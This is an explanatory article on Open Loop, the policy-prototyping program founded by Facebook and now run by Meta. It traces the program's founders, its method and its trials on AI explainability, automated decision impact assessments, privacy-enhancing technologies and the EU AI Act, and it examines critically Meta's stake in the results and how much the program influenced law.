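# Open Loop: how Facebook founded its policy-testing program and how it grew under Meta

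## How Facebook started Open Loop, and who built it

Open Loop is a program in which companies try out rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, often before those rules take effect, and report the results to policymakers. Facebook started the program and pays for it. The company has since renamed itself Meta, and Open Loop's website now describes the program as Meta's. Regulators, universities and civil society groups also take part, in what Facebook calls a consortium.

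Open Loop's method is policy prototyping, which means trying out a draft rule on a small group of those who would have to follow it, before anyone adopts or revises the rule. The text they try out, called the policy prototype, can be a mock law, a summary of existing government guidance, or a new set of recommendations. It usually comes with a playbook, a practical guide to following the text.

Feedzai, which sells software to fight financial crime, took part in the first European trial. One of its systems estimates how likely a person opening a bank account is to be a fraudster. *AI Impact Assessment* (2021), by Andrade and Kontschieder, who built the program at Facebook, reports that Feedzai applied a mock law to that system. The law required companies to assess the risks of automated decisions. A company like Feedzai might be unable to tell whether it or the bank using its software must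 do the assessment. The drafters would then learn of the problem while the wording is still easy to change.

Andrade and Kontschieder begin their case for the method with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who saw law as the enterprise of governing human conduct by rules. On this view, a law has a purpose and can fail to achieve it, and such failures are especially hard to predict with new technology. Legislators debate proposals at length, but the proposals are "seldom tested in practice". A bad law may then cost too much to obey or enforce, or unintentionally infringe rights.

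Software makers give rough alpha and beta versions to testers and fix what the testers find before the general release. Facebook borrowed both terms in the post that launched the program, *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), which described alpha phases to research and test different ways of regulating and beta phases to refine them. Keepler (2021), a Spanish software company in the European trial, likewise described the aim as applying the methods of technology development to public policy.

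Governments have run pilots since the 1960s, Kontschieder (2018) wrote in *Prototyping in Policy*. Her main example was Finland's two-year trial of an unconditional basic income for unemployed people. She objected that pilots tend to be fairly finished already, and that some serve more to win political support than to learn anything. She thought a prototype should come earlier and cost less. She also doubted that policy organizations were ready for prototyping, since they treat having to review a policy as a failure.

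Policy prototyping is a form of experimental governance, in which rule-makers set provisional goals, test them and revise them. Governments ran the pilots that Kontschieder had in mind, whereas Open Loop was organized by Facebook, a company with a large stake in how the rules turned out.

### When it began

Open Loop's earliest documented activity was a trial in Singapore, which *AI Transparency & Explainability* (Andrade, 2022) dates from April 2020 to March 2021. The trial tested Singapore's guidance on explainability, or how well a person can understand why an AI system gave a particular output. BasisAI, a local partner that mentored the participants, put the start in July 2020. Both dates could be right if the organizers spent the spring preparing and the companies joined in the summer. The European trial ran from September to November 2020. Facebook announced the program on January 11,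 2021, and published its first report, on the European trial, the same day.

Some sources also give 2019 as the founding date. Documents from that year do not confirm it, though they show Facebook running a similar program in the same city, Singapore. In October 2018, Facebook and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator whose remit includes data protection, announced a six-month program for startups (IMDA, *Startup Station Singapore will be Facebook's first data innovation startup program*, 2018). It opened in February 2019. Between May and August, the startups worked on better ways of asking users for consent, with help from Trust, Transparency and Control Labs (TTC Labs), Facebook's design program on privacy and transparency. TTC Labs' report on those sessions, *People-centric Approaches to Notice, Consent, and Disclosure* (2019), already contains the phrase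 "policy prototyping" and plans for a second season in 2020 on subjects including algorithmic transparency, but it does not mention Open Loop.

IMDA dates its policy prototyping with Facebook from October 2018 in *About Policy Prototyping*, where it lists Open Loop's Singapore report among the results of four "seasons" of one partnership. The 2019 date may come from counting from the first season. The documents trace Open Loop itself back only to April 2020.

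The work began before the name Open Loop appeared in any dated text, and the earliest to use it are the launch post and the report published with it. In June 2020 Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president for global affairs, described the Singapore trial in *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020) as a pilot run through the startup program, by then called Facebook Accelerator Singapore, but gave it no name. Even at the launch, the startups that Facebook quoted spoke of the "Policy Prototyping Program". One of them, the Italian health company RiAtlas, called it "Facebook's ADIA Policy Prototyping Program", after the Automated Decision Impact Assessment, the risk assessment under test in Europe.

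### TTC Labs and the founders

Open Loop overlapped with TTC Labs, another Facebook program, but was not necessarily an offshoot of it. Facebook launched TTC Labs in 2017, and by July 2020 it had held 28 one-day Design Jam workshops in 11 cities, according to Meta's *Privacy Transparency White Paper*. Both programs involved IMDA and some of the same startups. When Facebook (2020) announced the accelerator's second intake on March 31, 2020, the fourteen companies included Trabble, Halosis, Qiscus and TravelFlan. All four were also among the twelve participants in Open Loop's Singapore trial, and Andrade thanks TTC Labs as a partner in that trial.

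The programs worked side by side and probably learned from each other, but neither Facebook nor IMDA says in these documents that one grew out of the other. They also produced different things. TTC Labs' startups mostly designed screens. For example, Waitrr, a food-ordering app, drew a hamburger whose ingredients stood for the layers of personal information a customer might agree to share. Open Loop gave its participants a rule, and their comments on its text were much of what the organizers wanted.

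Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade, who signed the launch post, is a lawyer by training. He earned his first law degree in Lisbon and a doctorate at the European University Institute in Italy in 2011. Before Facebook, he worked at Portugal's telecommunications regulator, the European Commission, the browser maker Mozilla and the business software company Workday, according to CogX's speaker biography, *Norberto Andrade*. He joined Facebook in 2016, according to IE University's *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*, and worked on privacy and public policy. By the time of the launch he was Global Policy Lead for Digital and AI Ethics, and he later became Director of AI Policy.

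IE University, the Spanish university where he teaches, calls him the "creator and founder of Open Loop". Such profiles are usually based on information from their subject, but he also signed the announcement and wrote or co-wrote the reports on the first two trials, so there is little reason to doubt the description. According to the profile, he began leading the program in 2020, which is further evidence against the 2019 date.

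Verena Kontschieder seems to have brought much of the method to Open Loop. In early 2018 she was a visiting researcher at Stanford's Center for Design Research, writing a doctorate on the policy labs that governments had begun to set up, according to Open Law Lab's *Sketching the rise of government policy labs* (2018). Her essay that October accompanied a Stanford conference on prototyping for policy. *Prototyping for policy* (Buchanan, 2018), a British civil servant's account of the event, describes lawyers, policymakers and technologists meeting designers there, so people were discussing the idea well before Facebook took it up.

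The first Open Loop report cites Kontschieder's essay and repeats its description of a prototype as a "low-resource, more quickly deployed version of the thing", with "an idea" in place of "the thing". Andrade's Singapore report gives her title as AI Policy Program Manager and credits her with coordinating and managing that trial. According to her biography at the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, she "launched, piloted, analyzed, and scaled" Open Loop. Andrade's profiles make overlapping claims for him. Perhaps he supplied the mandate and handled the legal side while she supplied the design research and ran the trials, but nobody has published an account of how they divided the work.

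Erin Egan, the company's chief privacy officer for policy, was more senior. In her July 2020 white paper on privacy notices (the one with the count of Design Jams), she also argued more generally for "policy co-creation", in which regulators and companies prototype and test policies before putting them fully into force. She later wrote Meta's foreword to the Singapore report. Andrade's first job at Facebook was also in privacy policy, which suggests that Open Loop developed in Egan's part of the company. Later leaders include Laura Galindo, whom RegHorizon lists as head of the program.

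### How a trial works

At the launch, Facebook described a four-step process. First, the consortium writes a policy prototype. Companies then apply it to their own products and answer questions about how clear, applicable and effective they find it. Next, the organizers and participants use the answers to improve the text. Finally, Open Loop delivers recommendations to policymakers.

The website now has a fuller version. Open Loop's *How we work* still promises "four main steps", but five follow:

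1. Problem analysis. The organizers establish what the regulator wants to achieve, what stage the policy has reached, and which requirements look unclear, costly or technically unfeasible. From this they draw up a theory of change, an account of what has to happen for the policy to reach its goal.
2. Program initiation. They assemble the consortium. Policymakers give strategic guidance and vet the outcomes, academics bring subject knowledge, civil society groups speak for the people the technology affects, and companies do the testing.
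3. Prototype design. The partners write the prototype and the playbook, together with a test framework for judging whether the prototype meets its goals.
4. Execution and testing. The companies work through the prototype and playbook. The organizers look at clarity, effectiveness, the costs of compliance and enforcement, the effects on different groups, and unintended consequences.
5. Evaluation and report. The organizers publish the results with recommendations.

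Most of the added steps come before drafting. Asking first what the regulator wants to achieve makes it harder to test a text that addresses no one's problem. Revising the prototype after the test is no longer a separate step. Improvement now comes through the recommendations, so it depends on whether a policymaker adopts them.

An Open Loop trial differs from a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms test products under supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Financial regulators had used sandboxes for years by the time Egan wrote about them. Firms in a sandbox may get temporary relief from a legal duty, while firms in an Open Loop trial keep all their existing duties and take on a hypothetical one. Taking part carries no risk of a penalty, and the organizers don't judge the firms' products. The trial can go ahead without a regulator, which makes it quick to arrange.

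The drawback is that enforcement goes untested. Andrade and Kontschieder concede this about the European trial and say that regulators should join later ones. Facebook itself did not always distinguish policy prototyping from regulatory sandboxes. The 2019 Singapore accelerator offered startups a regulatory sandbox, and Clegg's 2020 post mentions sandboxes and policy prototyping together.

### Who decides what

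Facebook made most of the decisions in Europe in 2020, although the consortium officially shares the work. Andrade and Kontschieder write that "we chose the topic", which was Facebook's own proposal. In June 2020 the company had objected to a European Commission plan for outside checks on high-risk AI systems before they went on the market. It proposed that companies assess their own risks instead, on the model of the Data Protection Impact Assessment that EU data protection law (the GDPR) already requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

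Facebook and the consulting firm Considerati led the work on a mock law and playbook based on that proposal. The organizers then picked ten startups to try them, and Andrade and Kontschieder wrote up the results. Facebook therefore proposed the rule, arranged its test and reported the outcome, which it called "very promising". The startups' comments on the text still have value, since they can show that a definition is confusing no matter who wrote it. There is more reason for caution about the broader conclusion that self-assessment works better than prescriptive rules, because Facebook held that view before the trial began.

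The regulator was more involved in Singapore. Andrade's team condensed the government's Model AI Governance Framework and its companion guide into a policy prototype. IMDA gave advice at each phase, and its assistant chief executive, Yeong Zee Kin, wrote a foreword to the report. But Meta designed and ran the program and was one of the twelve organizations that tested the prototype, and Andrade wrote the report.

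## The first two trials: Singapore and Europe, 2020–2021

### Singapore: testing the government's guidance

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a companion self-assessment guide in January 2020. Both are voluntary and ask organizations to make AI decisions "explainable, transparent and fair" and to put people's interests first. Facebook worked with IMDA and its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) to find out whether companies could act on that advice.

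Most of the twelve participants came through the accelerator that Facebook ran with IMDA, according to Andrade's *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2022), but not all of them were startups. Each picked one of its own AI products to explain. Bukalapak, a large Indonesian online marketplace, chose a tool that scores sellers for the likelihood of a scam. The consulting firm Deloitte chose one that predicts which customers a business will lose, and Ngee Ann Polytechnic chose a chatbot that helps students enroll. Facebook also took part, with Favorites, a setting that lets people choose up to 30 friends and pages whose posts then appear higher in their News Feed. Some of the feedback may therefore have come from the organizer's own staff, but Andrade leaves most quotations anonymous, so readers can't tell how much.

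Before building anything, each company had to decide what kind of explanation it wanted to give. Andrade's team called the result an "explainability scenario". It had four parts:

- **Audience:** a regulator, a business partner, a consumer or society in general.
- **Context:** an investigation, a complaint, a business relationship or ordinary use.
- **Purpose:** one of seven aims, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI or letting them opt out.
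- **Content:** one of six kinds of information, such as the reasons for an output, the data behind it or who is responsible for the system.

A seller who complains about a bad scam score needs different information from an auditor investigating the tool that produced the score. Each company worked on two scenarios.

The organizers followed the work through an app for smartphones and computers, a method they borrowed from market research. They used it to send the companies "missions", which could be questions, small tasks, short videos to record or interview requests. They wanted to see how people used the guidance during their normal work, and the pandemic also ruled out many meetings.

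In the foundational phase, the first of three, the companies evaluated the text of the policy prototype. They found it clear, and one was surprised at "how easy it was to digest this document". They also said it made them think about risks they had overlooked. "Before this program, we never really considered AI ethics", one said. But they doubted they could turn the text into concrete steps. They wanted ways to measure progress, examples of failure, and advice for each stage of building an AI system.

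Andrade concludes from this that the text was effective in raising awareness and pointing out risks. This result is modest because the framework is meant to make AI explainable and fair, and the evidence is participants' own accounts of their thinking.

The second phase, called procedural, was about the technical side. The companies chose methods for explaining their models, with help from mentors, a software platform and a technical guide. They described four trade-offs:

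- **Security.** A detailed explanation can help people game a system. Some companies wanted to keep part of the workings hidden for this reason. Others replied that an explanation suited to an ordinary user contains too little to help an attacker.
- **Accuracy.** One company said that simple models such as decision trees are easy to explain but perform worse than opaque ones. Andrade notes that some researchers dispute this, and argue that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start.
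- **Intellectual property.** Publishing source code can give away trade secrets. Nodeflux (an Indonesian computer vision company), Bukalapak and Deloitte thought explainability should come first where a system can seriously affect people's lives.
- **Understanding.** Too much detail can confuse people or even frighten them. Bukalapak suggested starting with the simplest explanation and letting people ask for more.

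The companies also argued about the framework's "principle of equivalence", which some had found unclear. Under this principle, AI decisions should meet the same disclosure standards as human ones. Participants mostly accepted this for decisions with a large effect on someone's life, but resisted a general rule.

In the delivery phase, the companies designed the screens that would show people the explanations. Halosis, which makes software for online sellers, let sellers choose whether to answer customers themselves or have a "virtual assistant" do it automatically. The plan was to test the designs with their intended users, but there wasn't enough time or money, so some of the companies presented drafts and mock-ups at a closing workshop instead. As a result, the trial produced no evidence on whether the explanations helped anyone understand the systems.

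Andrade acknowledges that the organizers underestimated the technical work, that the companies' commitment rose and fell, and that two scenarios each were too many. He advises future organizers to use one.

In response to the complaint about concrete steps, he recommends that policymakers help companies estimate the cost and value of explainability, tailor guidance to particular roles and industries, and link that guidance to toolkits and training. He also calls for more collaboration with companies and more experiments of this kind.

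The results came out in July 2022, sixteen months after the trial ended, and it is unclear what IMDA did with them. In his foreword, Yeong praises the advice to link guidance to practical design. He also mentions A.I. Verify, a testing toolkit that Singapore launched that year. It sounds like the yardstick the companies had asked for, but he does not credit the trial with it. Open Loop's web page on the trial, *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*, repeats the recommendations but lists no changes to the framework.

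### Europe: Facebook's proposal becomes a mock law

The European trial grew out of Facebook's objection to the European Commission's plan for outside checks on high-risk AI. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed to treat an AI system as high-risk if it was used in a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and that use was likely to cause significant risks. Facebook argued that checking such systems in advance risked "unnecessarily overburdening AI developers".

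Andrade and Kontschieder write that under Facebook's alternative, the ADIA, regulators could still step in if a company failed to assess its own system properly or to take reasonable measures against the risks it found. A company would have to consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk remained that it could not reasonably reduce.

Considerati, which wrote the mock law with Facebook, also worked on the method and the analysis. It had published its own AI impact assessment in 2018, so it knew the subject well and already favored such assessments. Open Loop worked with the firm again on the later trial of the EU AI Act.

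The mock law had five articles. The central one, Article 4, required anyone using an automated decision system (the "user") to assess its risks first. If the system was likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the user had to carry out a full ADIA with at least four parts: a description of the system, a review of the training data, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures planned to address them. Possible discrimination, possible manipulation or large-scale use always required an ADIA.

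The playbook added a ten-step method, a list of values that AI can affect, a catalog of harms, and examples of safeguards. The organizers held it back until the last week because regulators often issue guidance only after a law takes effect. The delay also let them see what the companies could do with the law alone.

### Four weeks with Feedzai

The first week began with a workshop, after which the ten companies answered questions about the law's main terms. The definition of an automated decision system was so broad that it could cover software that only draws charts. Allegro.ai, which sells tools for building AI, found that none of the roles defined in the law fit it. The translation service Unbabel and the face-swapping app Reface took part only in the first week.

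In the second week, the remaining companies carried out a trial assessment. Feedzai examined its system for scoring the fraud risk of new bank accounts. It noted that wrongly rejected applicants suffer economic harm, and that the system might reject people of a certain age, neighborhood or job more often than others. It also saw a problem outside its own data. People without a bank account cannot get credit, so they cannot show that they would repay it. Feedzai's safeguards included monthly checks for bias and choosing models for fairness as well as accuracy.

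Feedzai described itself as the "developer" and the bank as the "user". On that reading, Article 4 required the bank, which was not in the trial, to do the assessment. So Feedzai was practicing an assessment that its customers would have had to do, presumably with its help.

The third week was for looking back on the exercise. Feedzai worried that the law did not explain how to judge whether a safeguard works, and so might leave too much to the company doing the assessment. This is a strong criticism of a system of self-assessment, especially from a company that had done the exercise thoroughly.

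The playbook arrived in the fourth week. Feedzai said the list of values alone made the assessment easier, but it still wanted concrete examples of how to rate a risk as low, medium or high.

### What the European trial found

Participants called the law clear, but only half were confident they could comply using the legal text alone. After reading the playbook, all of them said they would change their assessments.

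Andrade and Kontschieder also counted how many companies had taken each of the playbook's ten steps before seeing it. All had described their system and considered whom it affected. Only 60% had looked for conflicts between values, and 40% had assessed the consequences of their safeguards. Their report does not give the number of companies behind these percentages. There were probably five, because the percentages are all multiples of 20, which eight companies could not produce without heavy rounding.

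Most companies looked for faults in their systems, such as biased data or poor accuracy. They paid much less attention to how a system might affect people even when it worked as intended. RiAtlas, for example, makes software that classifies patients' health to help doctors decide on care. It didn't notice until it used the playbook that insurers might use the results to tailor policies to individual patients.

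The law was also meant to make companies judge how serious each risk was and whether their safeguards had reduced it enough. Most skipped judging seriousness, which the text did not explicitly require, and had trouble judging their safeguards. Reface's app, for instance, could watermark its videos, but it is very hard to know before release whether watermarks would stop people from using the videos to mislead. Andrade and Kontschieder call the law on its own "only partly successful" in one place and effective overall in another, but their evidence better supports the first verdict.

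There is little evidence on how much time an ADIA would take. Participants most often estimated 5 to 50 hours, and the organizers saw no sign that this would overburden them. But the companies had done only a rough version, and according to the report, a comprehensive risk assessment can take from three months to over a year.

The main recommendation was to write a procedure for assessing risk into law instead of a fixed list of high-risk sectors and uses. Duties such as human oversight would then depend on the risks a company found. Lawmakers should also:

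- publish practical guidance together with the law;
- state exactly which kinds of risk and which values companies must consider;
- make companies justify their safeguards;
- define more clearly who in the supply chain is responsible for what;
- combine the ADIA with the DPIA, so that companies don't do the same work twice.

Andrade and Kontschieder redrafted Article 4 along these lines. Their version would also require a company to say whether using the system was legitimate and necessary.

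The paper on the trial lists four limits: few companies, little time, no enforcement, and only startups and somewhat larger "scale-ups". Open Loop chose small companies partly to make sure that firms with few resources could cope. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a company of Facebook's size would assess itself, although Facebook had proposed the rule.

### Facebook's stake in the result

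The main objection to the European trial is that Facebook had an interest in the outcome, which is clearest in the report's advice to lawmakers. The report urges the Commission to take a procedural approach rather than "an inflexible prescriptive approach like that proposed in its AI White Paper". It recommends the same for the Digital Services Act, then a proposed law with special duties for very large online platforms, such as Facebook. In Facebook's launch post, one participant, Evo Pricing, praised the company for "nudging the public agenda".

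Facebook published the mock law and the playbook in full under an open license, so anyone can criticize them or repeat the trial. The report includes unfavorable findings about the proposal, including skipped steps and low confidence in the legal text. The final survey was anonymous, which made it easier for participants to be frank. Outside experts came to the workshops, including Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. In the report, Open Loop also invites regulators to join later trials and lawmakers to run larger ones, with or without Open Loop.

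These replies are only partly convincing. The report thanks the experts by name but does not record their individual views on the proposal. The unflattering findings have also become less prominent over time. The website's current page on the trial, Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, says that the program "demonstrated the effectiveness of ADIA assessments" but omits that only half the participants felt able to comply based on the law alone.

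Openness also can't make up for the companies having tested only one approach. A trial like this can expose unclear wording and show that companies skip a step or that small firms can manage a rough version of the task. The advice to publish guidance with the law has the best support because the same companies worked first without the playbook and then with it, though they might have found new risks on a second look anyway.

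The trial did not test the Commission's plan, so it cannot show that self-assessment works better. Andrade and Kontschieder nevertheless write that a procedural approach "will do a better job" of helping companies assess risk. Some of their results could support the opposite view. If companies tend to overlook wider harms and cannot tell whether their safeguards are sufficient, that is a reason to have someone else check. The organizers could have asked an outside auditor to examine Feedzai's fraud scoring too, and compared the auditor's list of risks with Feedzai's.

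## Latin America and the EU AI Act: growth under the Meta name, 2021–2023

### Mexico: a new framework

In February 2021, a month after the public launch, Open Loop began a trial in Mexico on explainability, the subject it was still testing in Singapore. The organizers wrote their own governance framework and playbook rather than condensing government guidance as in Singapore. Ten Mexican companies that use AI tested the framework and playbook until August.

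Facebook's partners were C Minds, a Mexican technology policy organization, and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), through its responsible AI initiative, fAIr LAC. INAI, the national institute for access to information and data protection, supported the trial. According to Open Loop's page on the trial, the partnership helped align the work with national standards.

The published findings are general. Companies should explain their systems briefly and in plain language, including the reasons for a decision and how they process the data. They should put the explanations inside the product, as notices, messages or images, and make sure the benefits outweigh the cost. An expert could have given most of this advice without a trial. Open Loop's summary doesn't cover what the explanations cost the ten companies or which parts of the framework they misread, which would be more useful to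 know.

The report came out in August 2023, two years after the trial ended. Open Loop names no law, official guideline or company policy that resulted from it. INAI, the framework's most likely official user, had little time to act on the advice because Mexico abolished the institute within about two years of the report's publication. *Transparency guardians* (Kwoka, 2025), a study based on dozens of hours of interviews, describes INAI as a leader in its field but also as "recently extant", since it no longer existed by then.

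### What the new company name changed

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, after the Singapore and Mexican trials had ended but before their reports appeared. For Open Loop, this was mostly a change of label. Reports from 2022 describe the program as "supported by Meta (previously Facebook)", and Open Loop's homepage now calls it "Meta's Open Loop". The current wording makes it clearer that Meta is in charge, since "supported by" could mean that Meta was one of several supporters.

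After Facebook became Meta, Andrade still wrote reports, Considerati still helped with the European trials, and the program still used policy prototyping. Antonella Zarra, a new name in the program, wrote with Andrade on the EU AI Act and was AI Policy Program Manager, the title Kontschieder had held during the Singapore trial. There is no sign that this change was related to the renaming.

### Brazil and Uruguay: twin trials on privacy

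In September 2022 Open Loop started two trials on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques that let organizations use data while revealing less about the people in it. A hospital might add small random errors to its published statistics so that nobody can work out a single patient's record. Data protection laws tend to specify a result and leave the choice of technique to the organization. The organizers therefore wrote a playbook to help organizations choose a PET that meets the legal expectation. They gathered reactions through interviews, surveys and workshops until April 2023.

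The trials shared a design but had different partners, as Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the web page on Brazil, and Open Loop's matching page on Uruguay show:

| | Brazil | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 organizations | 10 organizations |
| Partners outside government | Instituto Liberdade Digital | C Minds and the IDB |
| Public bodies | The data protection authority (ANPD) and the secretariat of the national AI strategy | The digital government agency (AGESIC) and the data protection regulator (URCDP) |
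| Their role | Observers | Collaborators |
| Report | April 2024 | 2024 |

Uruguay's regulator was therefore more closely involved than Brazil's, at least on paper.

The recommendations suggest what barriers participants met. Open Loop wants policymakers to make clear that organizations may process personal data to make it less identifiable, so some participants were probably unsure whether the law allowed this. It also wants public money for open-source tools that small and medium-sized organizations could use off the shelf, which suggests that existing tools take too much skill or money. It recommends discussions to build skills and agree on what PETs are, which suggests that participants lacked some of those skills and a shared definition. Open Loop also suggests exploring all these subjects in regulatory sandboxes.

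The website gives the same five recommendations, word for word, for Brazil and Uruguay. Organizations in the two countries may have had the same problems. But the same program wrote the playbook and the advice for both, and its own views may have shaped the recommendations more than local differences did.

The fifth recommendation, a "flexible, risk-based approach to anonymization", matters most. It treats data as anonymous if the parties who might realistically get hold of them could not identify anyone, whereas a stricter test would require that nobody at all could. The argument for flexibility is that hardly any useful data set would pass the strict test, so companies would have little reason to try. The argument against it is that data that look safe today can become identifiable when later combined with another data set. Nineteen organizations' experience with a playbook can't settle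 that dispute. Data protection laws generally don't cover anonymous data, so a looser test would free companies, including Meta, from many duties.

### Testing the EU AI Act

Open Loop's largest trial of these years was in Europe, where it asked companies whether they could work with the proposed AI Act. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, would require companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market to manage risks, use good data, document their systems and make human oversight possible. This was close to the prescriptive approach that Facebook had opposed in the ADIA trial. Meta had not written the text this time, but it helped choose which articles to test and design the questions.

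Its official partners were Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, Estonia's Ministry of Justice and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The consulting firms Considerati and Hyve Innovate supported the work. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through the European Parliament, gave the opening speech at the kick-off event.

The first phase of the AI Act trial ran for three weeks in June and July 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022). Open Loop's homepage dates the trial to September 2020, but that is when the ADIA trial began, seven months before the AI Act was proposed.

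The trial had three parts, or "pillars". The first was about whether companies could carry out the Act's requirements for AI systems. The second covered the Act's regulatory sandboxes and whether companies would want to join them. In the third, the organizers examined the Act's division of companies into "providers" and "users" and proposed an alternative. Five reports came out between November 2022 and June 2023. Three belong to the first pillar: the main survey, a closer study of risk management and transparency, and a report on when and how to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

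For the main survey, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions and held discussions on a closed online forum. Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and four had more than 250. Most joined by personal invitation, and some, such as Evo and Keepler, had been in the ADIA trial. Meta thanked them with talks by its AI researchers and offered advertising credits to companies selected for the second phase.

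This exercise was bigger than the ADIA trial but demanded less of each company. The companies on the forum read extracts from the Act, rated them and discussed hypothetical cases, rather than assessing their own products as Feedzai had. Their answers show whether people in the industry understood the text and expected to be able to follow it, but not whether they could. Later phases went further, with workshops and testing sessions, according to *Bridging the gap between tech and policy innovation in Europe* (2022), an account by the Danish participant 2021.AI.

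Andrade and Zarra concede that participants may have misjudged their own abilities, and that companies facing new duties may be biased. Several participants, including Credo AI, one of the most frequently quoted, sell AI governance software, so they also stand to gain from rules that their customers need help with.

### What the companies thought of the text

Under Article 3 of the proposal, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. A user is an organization that uses the system under its own authority. When a hospital uses an AI system, for example, the hospital is the user, and the law gives no role to the doctor or the patient. Participants found these definitions clear as written, but 45% of the 48 who answered disagreed that there is always a clear distinction between providers and users. More of them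 were comfortable with "intended purpose", another term in the article, which 77% said they could describe for their system.

The organizers then gave participants a hypothetical case in which an online retailer hires a consulting firm to build a model that selects job candidates. The consultants use training data from a marketing company and an open-source framework from a "social technology company". The model turns out to be biased against women. Participants most often blamed the retailer, which had ordered and used the model, and then the consultants, who should have checked it. Some blamed the supplier of the data. Few blamed the supplier of the framework, although Enzai, which sells AI governance software, asked what should happen if that supplier knew of a flaw and didn't disclose it. The framework supplier looks a lot like Meta, which developed the open-source framework PyTorch,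 so the organizer had a direct interest in the answer.

Article 10 drew the strongest objections. It required the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with suitable statistical properties. Participants thought "relevant" and "representative" were the most feasible requirements and rejected "free of errors" and "complete" as impossible. "Horrible, nothing's perfect, nor are data sets", wrote Watermelon, a Dutch chatbot company. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, said that data that are complete for one setting may be unfit for another, so a company would have to start again each time it used the system somewhere new.

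The organizers also showed participants an alternative from the European Parliament, under which data would have to be error-free and complete only as far as possible. Some thought this more realistic, while others said nobody would know what "as possible" meant.

Article 11 required technical documentation. Most participants thought they could document how a system works and performs, but only half of the 40 who answered understood how much detail to give about how it was developed. One item asked for photographs or illustrations of the product's external features and layout, which makes little sense for software. The translation company Translated asked, "What on Earth is meant by 'internal layout'?" Companies that build on someone else's pre-trained model had a more serious problem, because they often can't see how the supplier trained it. Participants also doubted that regulators would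 have enough staff to read all the documents.

Most participants said they would assess the risks of their systems even if the law did not require it. But the risks they gave as examples were mostly technical causes, such as biased data, and they said little about how people might be affected. The ADIA trial had found the same weakness in companies carrying out real assessments, so this is one of Open Loop's better-supported findings.

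Andrade and Zarra conclude that, despite the complaints, most participants found the tested provisions clear and feasible. The finding deserves more attention than it got, given Facebook's earlier objections to such rules.

### From nine recommendations to six

The November 2022 report ended with nine recommendations, which Andrade and Zarra called tentative. In March 2023 Meta published a shorter list of six, in a post by Andrade and Zarra, in *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*:

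1. Define more clearly who is responsible for what along the chain of companies that develop, supply and use an AI system.
2. Give more guidance on assessing risks and the quality of data, especially for smaller companies.
3. Make the data requirements realistic, with "best effort" in place of "complete" and "error-free".
4. Make the documentation rules clear and simple, with templates.
5. Distinguish between the different audiences for explanations, and make sure there are enough qualified people to oversee AI.
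6. Make the most of regulatory sandboxes, by giving companies legal certainty and a cooperative regulator.

The shorter list changes the findings in small ways that together make them sound more like a united request from industry for lighter rules. The report had recommended that authorities employ enough qualified staff to check the technical documentation, which would otherwise become a "paper tiger". The post leaves this out and warns instead that detailed rules could create red tape. It also says participants encouraged the "best effort" wording, although the forum had been divided on it. And it attributes the six recommendations to "European businesses", although the people who wrote the report had drafted the original nine themselves.

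The report attracted some outside attention. Whittaker (2022), in *EU AI Act*, summarized it for clients of the British law firm Burges Salmon as a guide to how the law might work in practice. In *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, Fuelle (2023), who worked for Credo AI and had spoken at the kick-off event, wrote that the company's part in the trial had helped "influence and shape the policy debate".

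### Agreement with the final Act, and influence on it

In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on its website, Open Loop makes the stronger claim that many of its key recommendations "were incorporated into the consolidated AI Act of 2024". The Act agrees with several of them, but that doesn't show that lawmakers took them from Open Loop.

The final Act matches Open Loop's recommendations most closely on data. It requires data sets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose, as the law firm CMS explains. This is nearly what Open Loop recommended, but the idea came from the Parliament, and the organizers had shown it to participants during the trial. At most, the trial gave lawmakers another reason to keep wording they already had.

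The match is looser on the division of roles. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* lists the parties under the final law as providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the law kept the old scheme but replaced "user" with "deployer". According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the subjects of the Act's article on the value chain include companies that modify someone else's model and the duty of companies in the chain to work together. Both address problems that participants had raised, but the Parliament's legal affairs committee had drafted amendments on shifting responsibilities by the end of August 2022, before Open Loop's first report on the Act. Andrade and Zarra's more distinctive idea was to define when a provider and a user who build a system together become "co-providers", a category that is not in the final list.

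The same pattern holds for sandboxes, which were in the Commission's proposal from the start. Genicot (2025) notes in *Implementing AI regulatory sandboxes* that the final Act makes them mandatory in every member state. The Act's definition, quoted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), allows testing "in real-world conditions" where appropriate. Open Loop had also argued for real-world testing, but Andrade and Zarra themselves note that the French and Czech governments had already put it into drafts while chairing the negotiations between member states.

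Open Loop may still have had some effect. Tudorache spoke at its event, Eva Maydell was an observer while working on the Act for one of the Parliament's committees, and the Estonian partners belonged to a government with a vote on the law. Any of them could have taken a point from the forum into the negotiations, or just as easily brought the lawmakers' ideas to Open Loop. But Open Loop offers no evidence of influence, such as an amendment that cited the trial or a negotiator who recalled changing a clause because of it.

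### A general case for experiments

In 2022 Open Loop also worked with Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, on a broader argument for experimental governance. Demos Helsinki announced background research, three events and a final report in *New project in collaboration with Open Loop*. It described Open Loop as "initiated and led by Meta" and acknowledged that marginalized communities often feel the harms of technology most.

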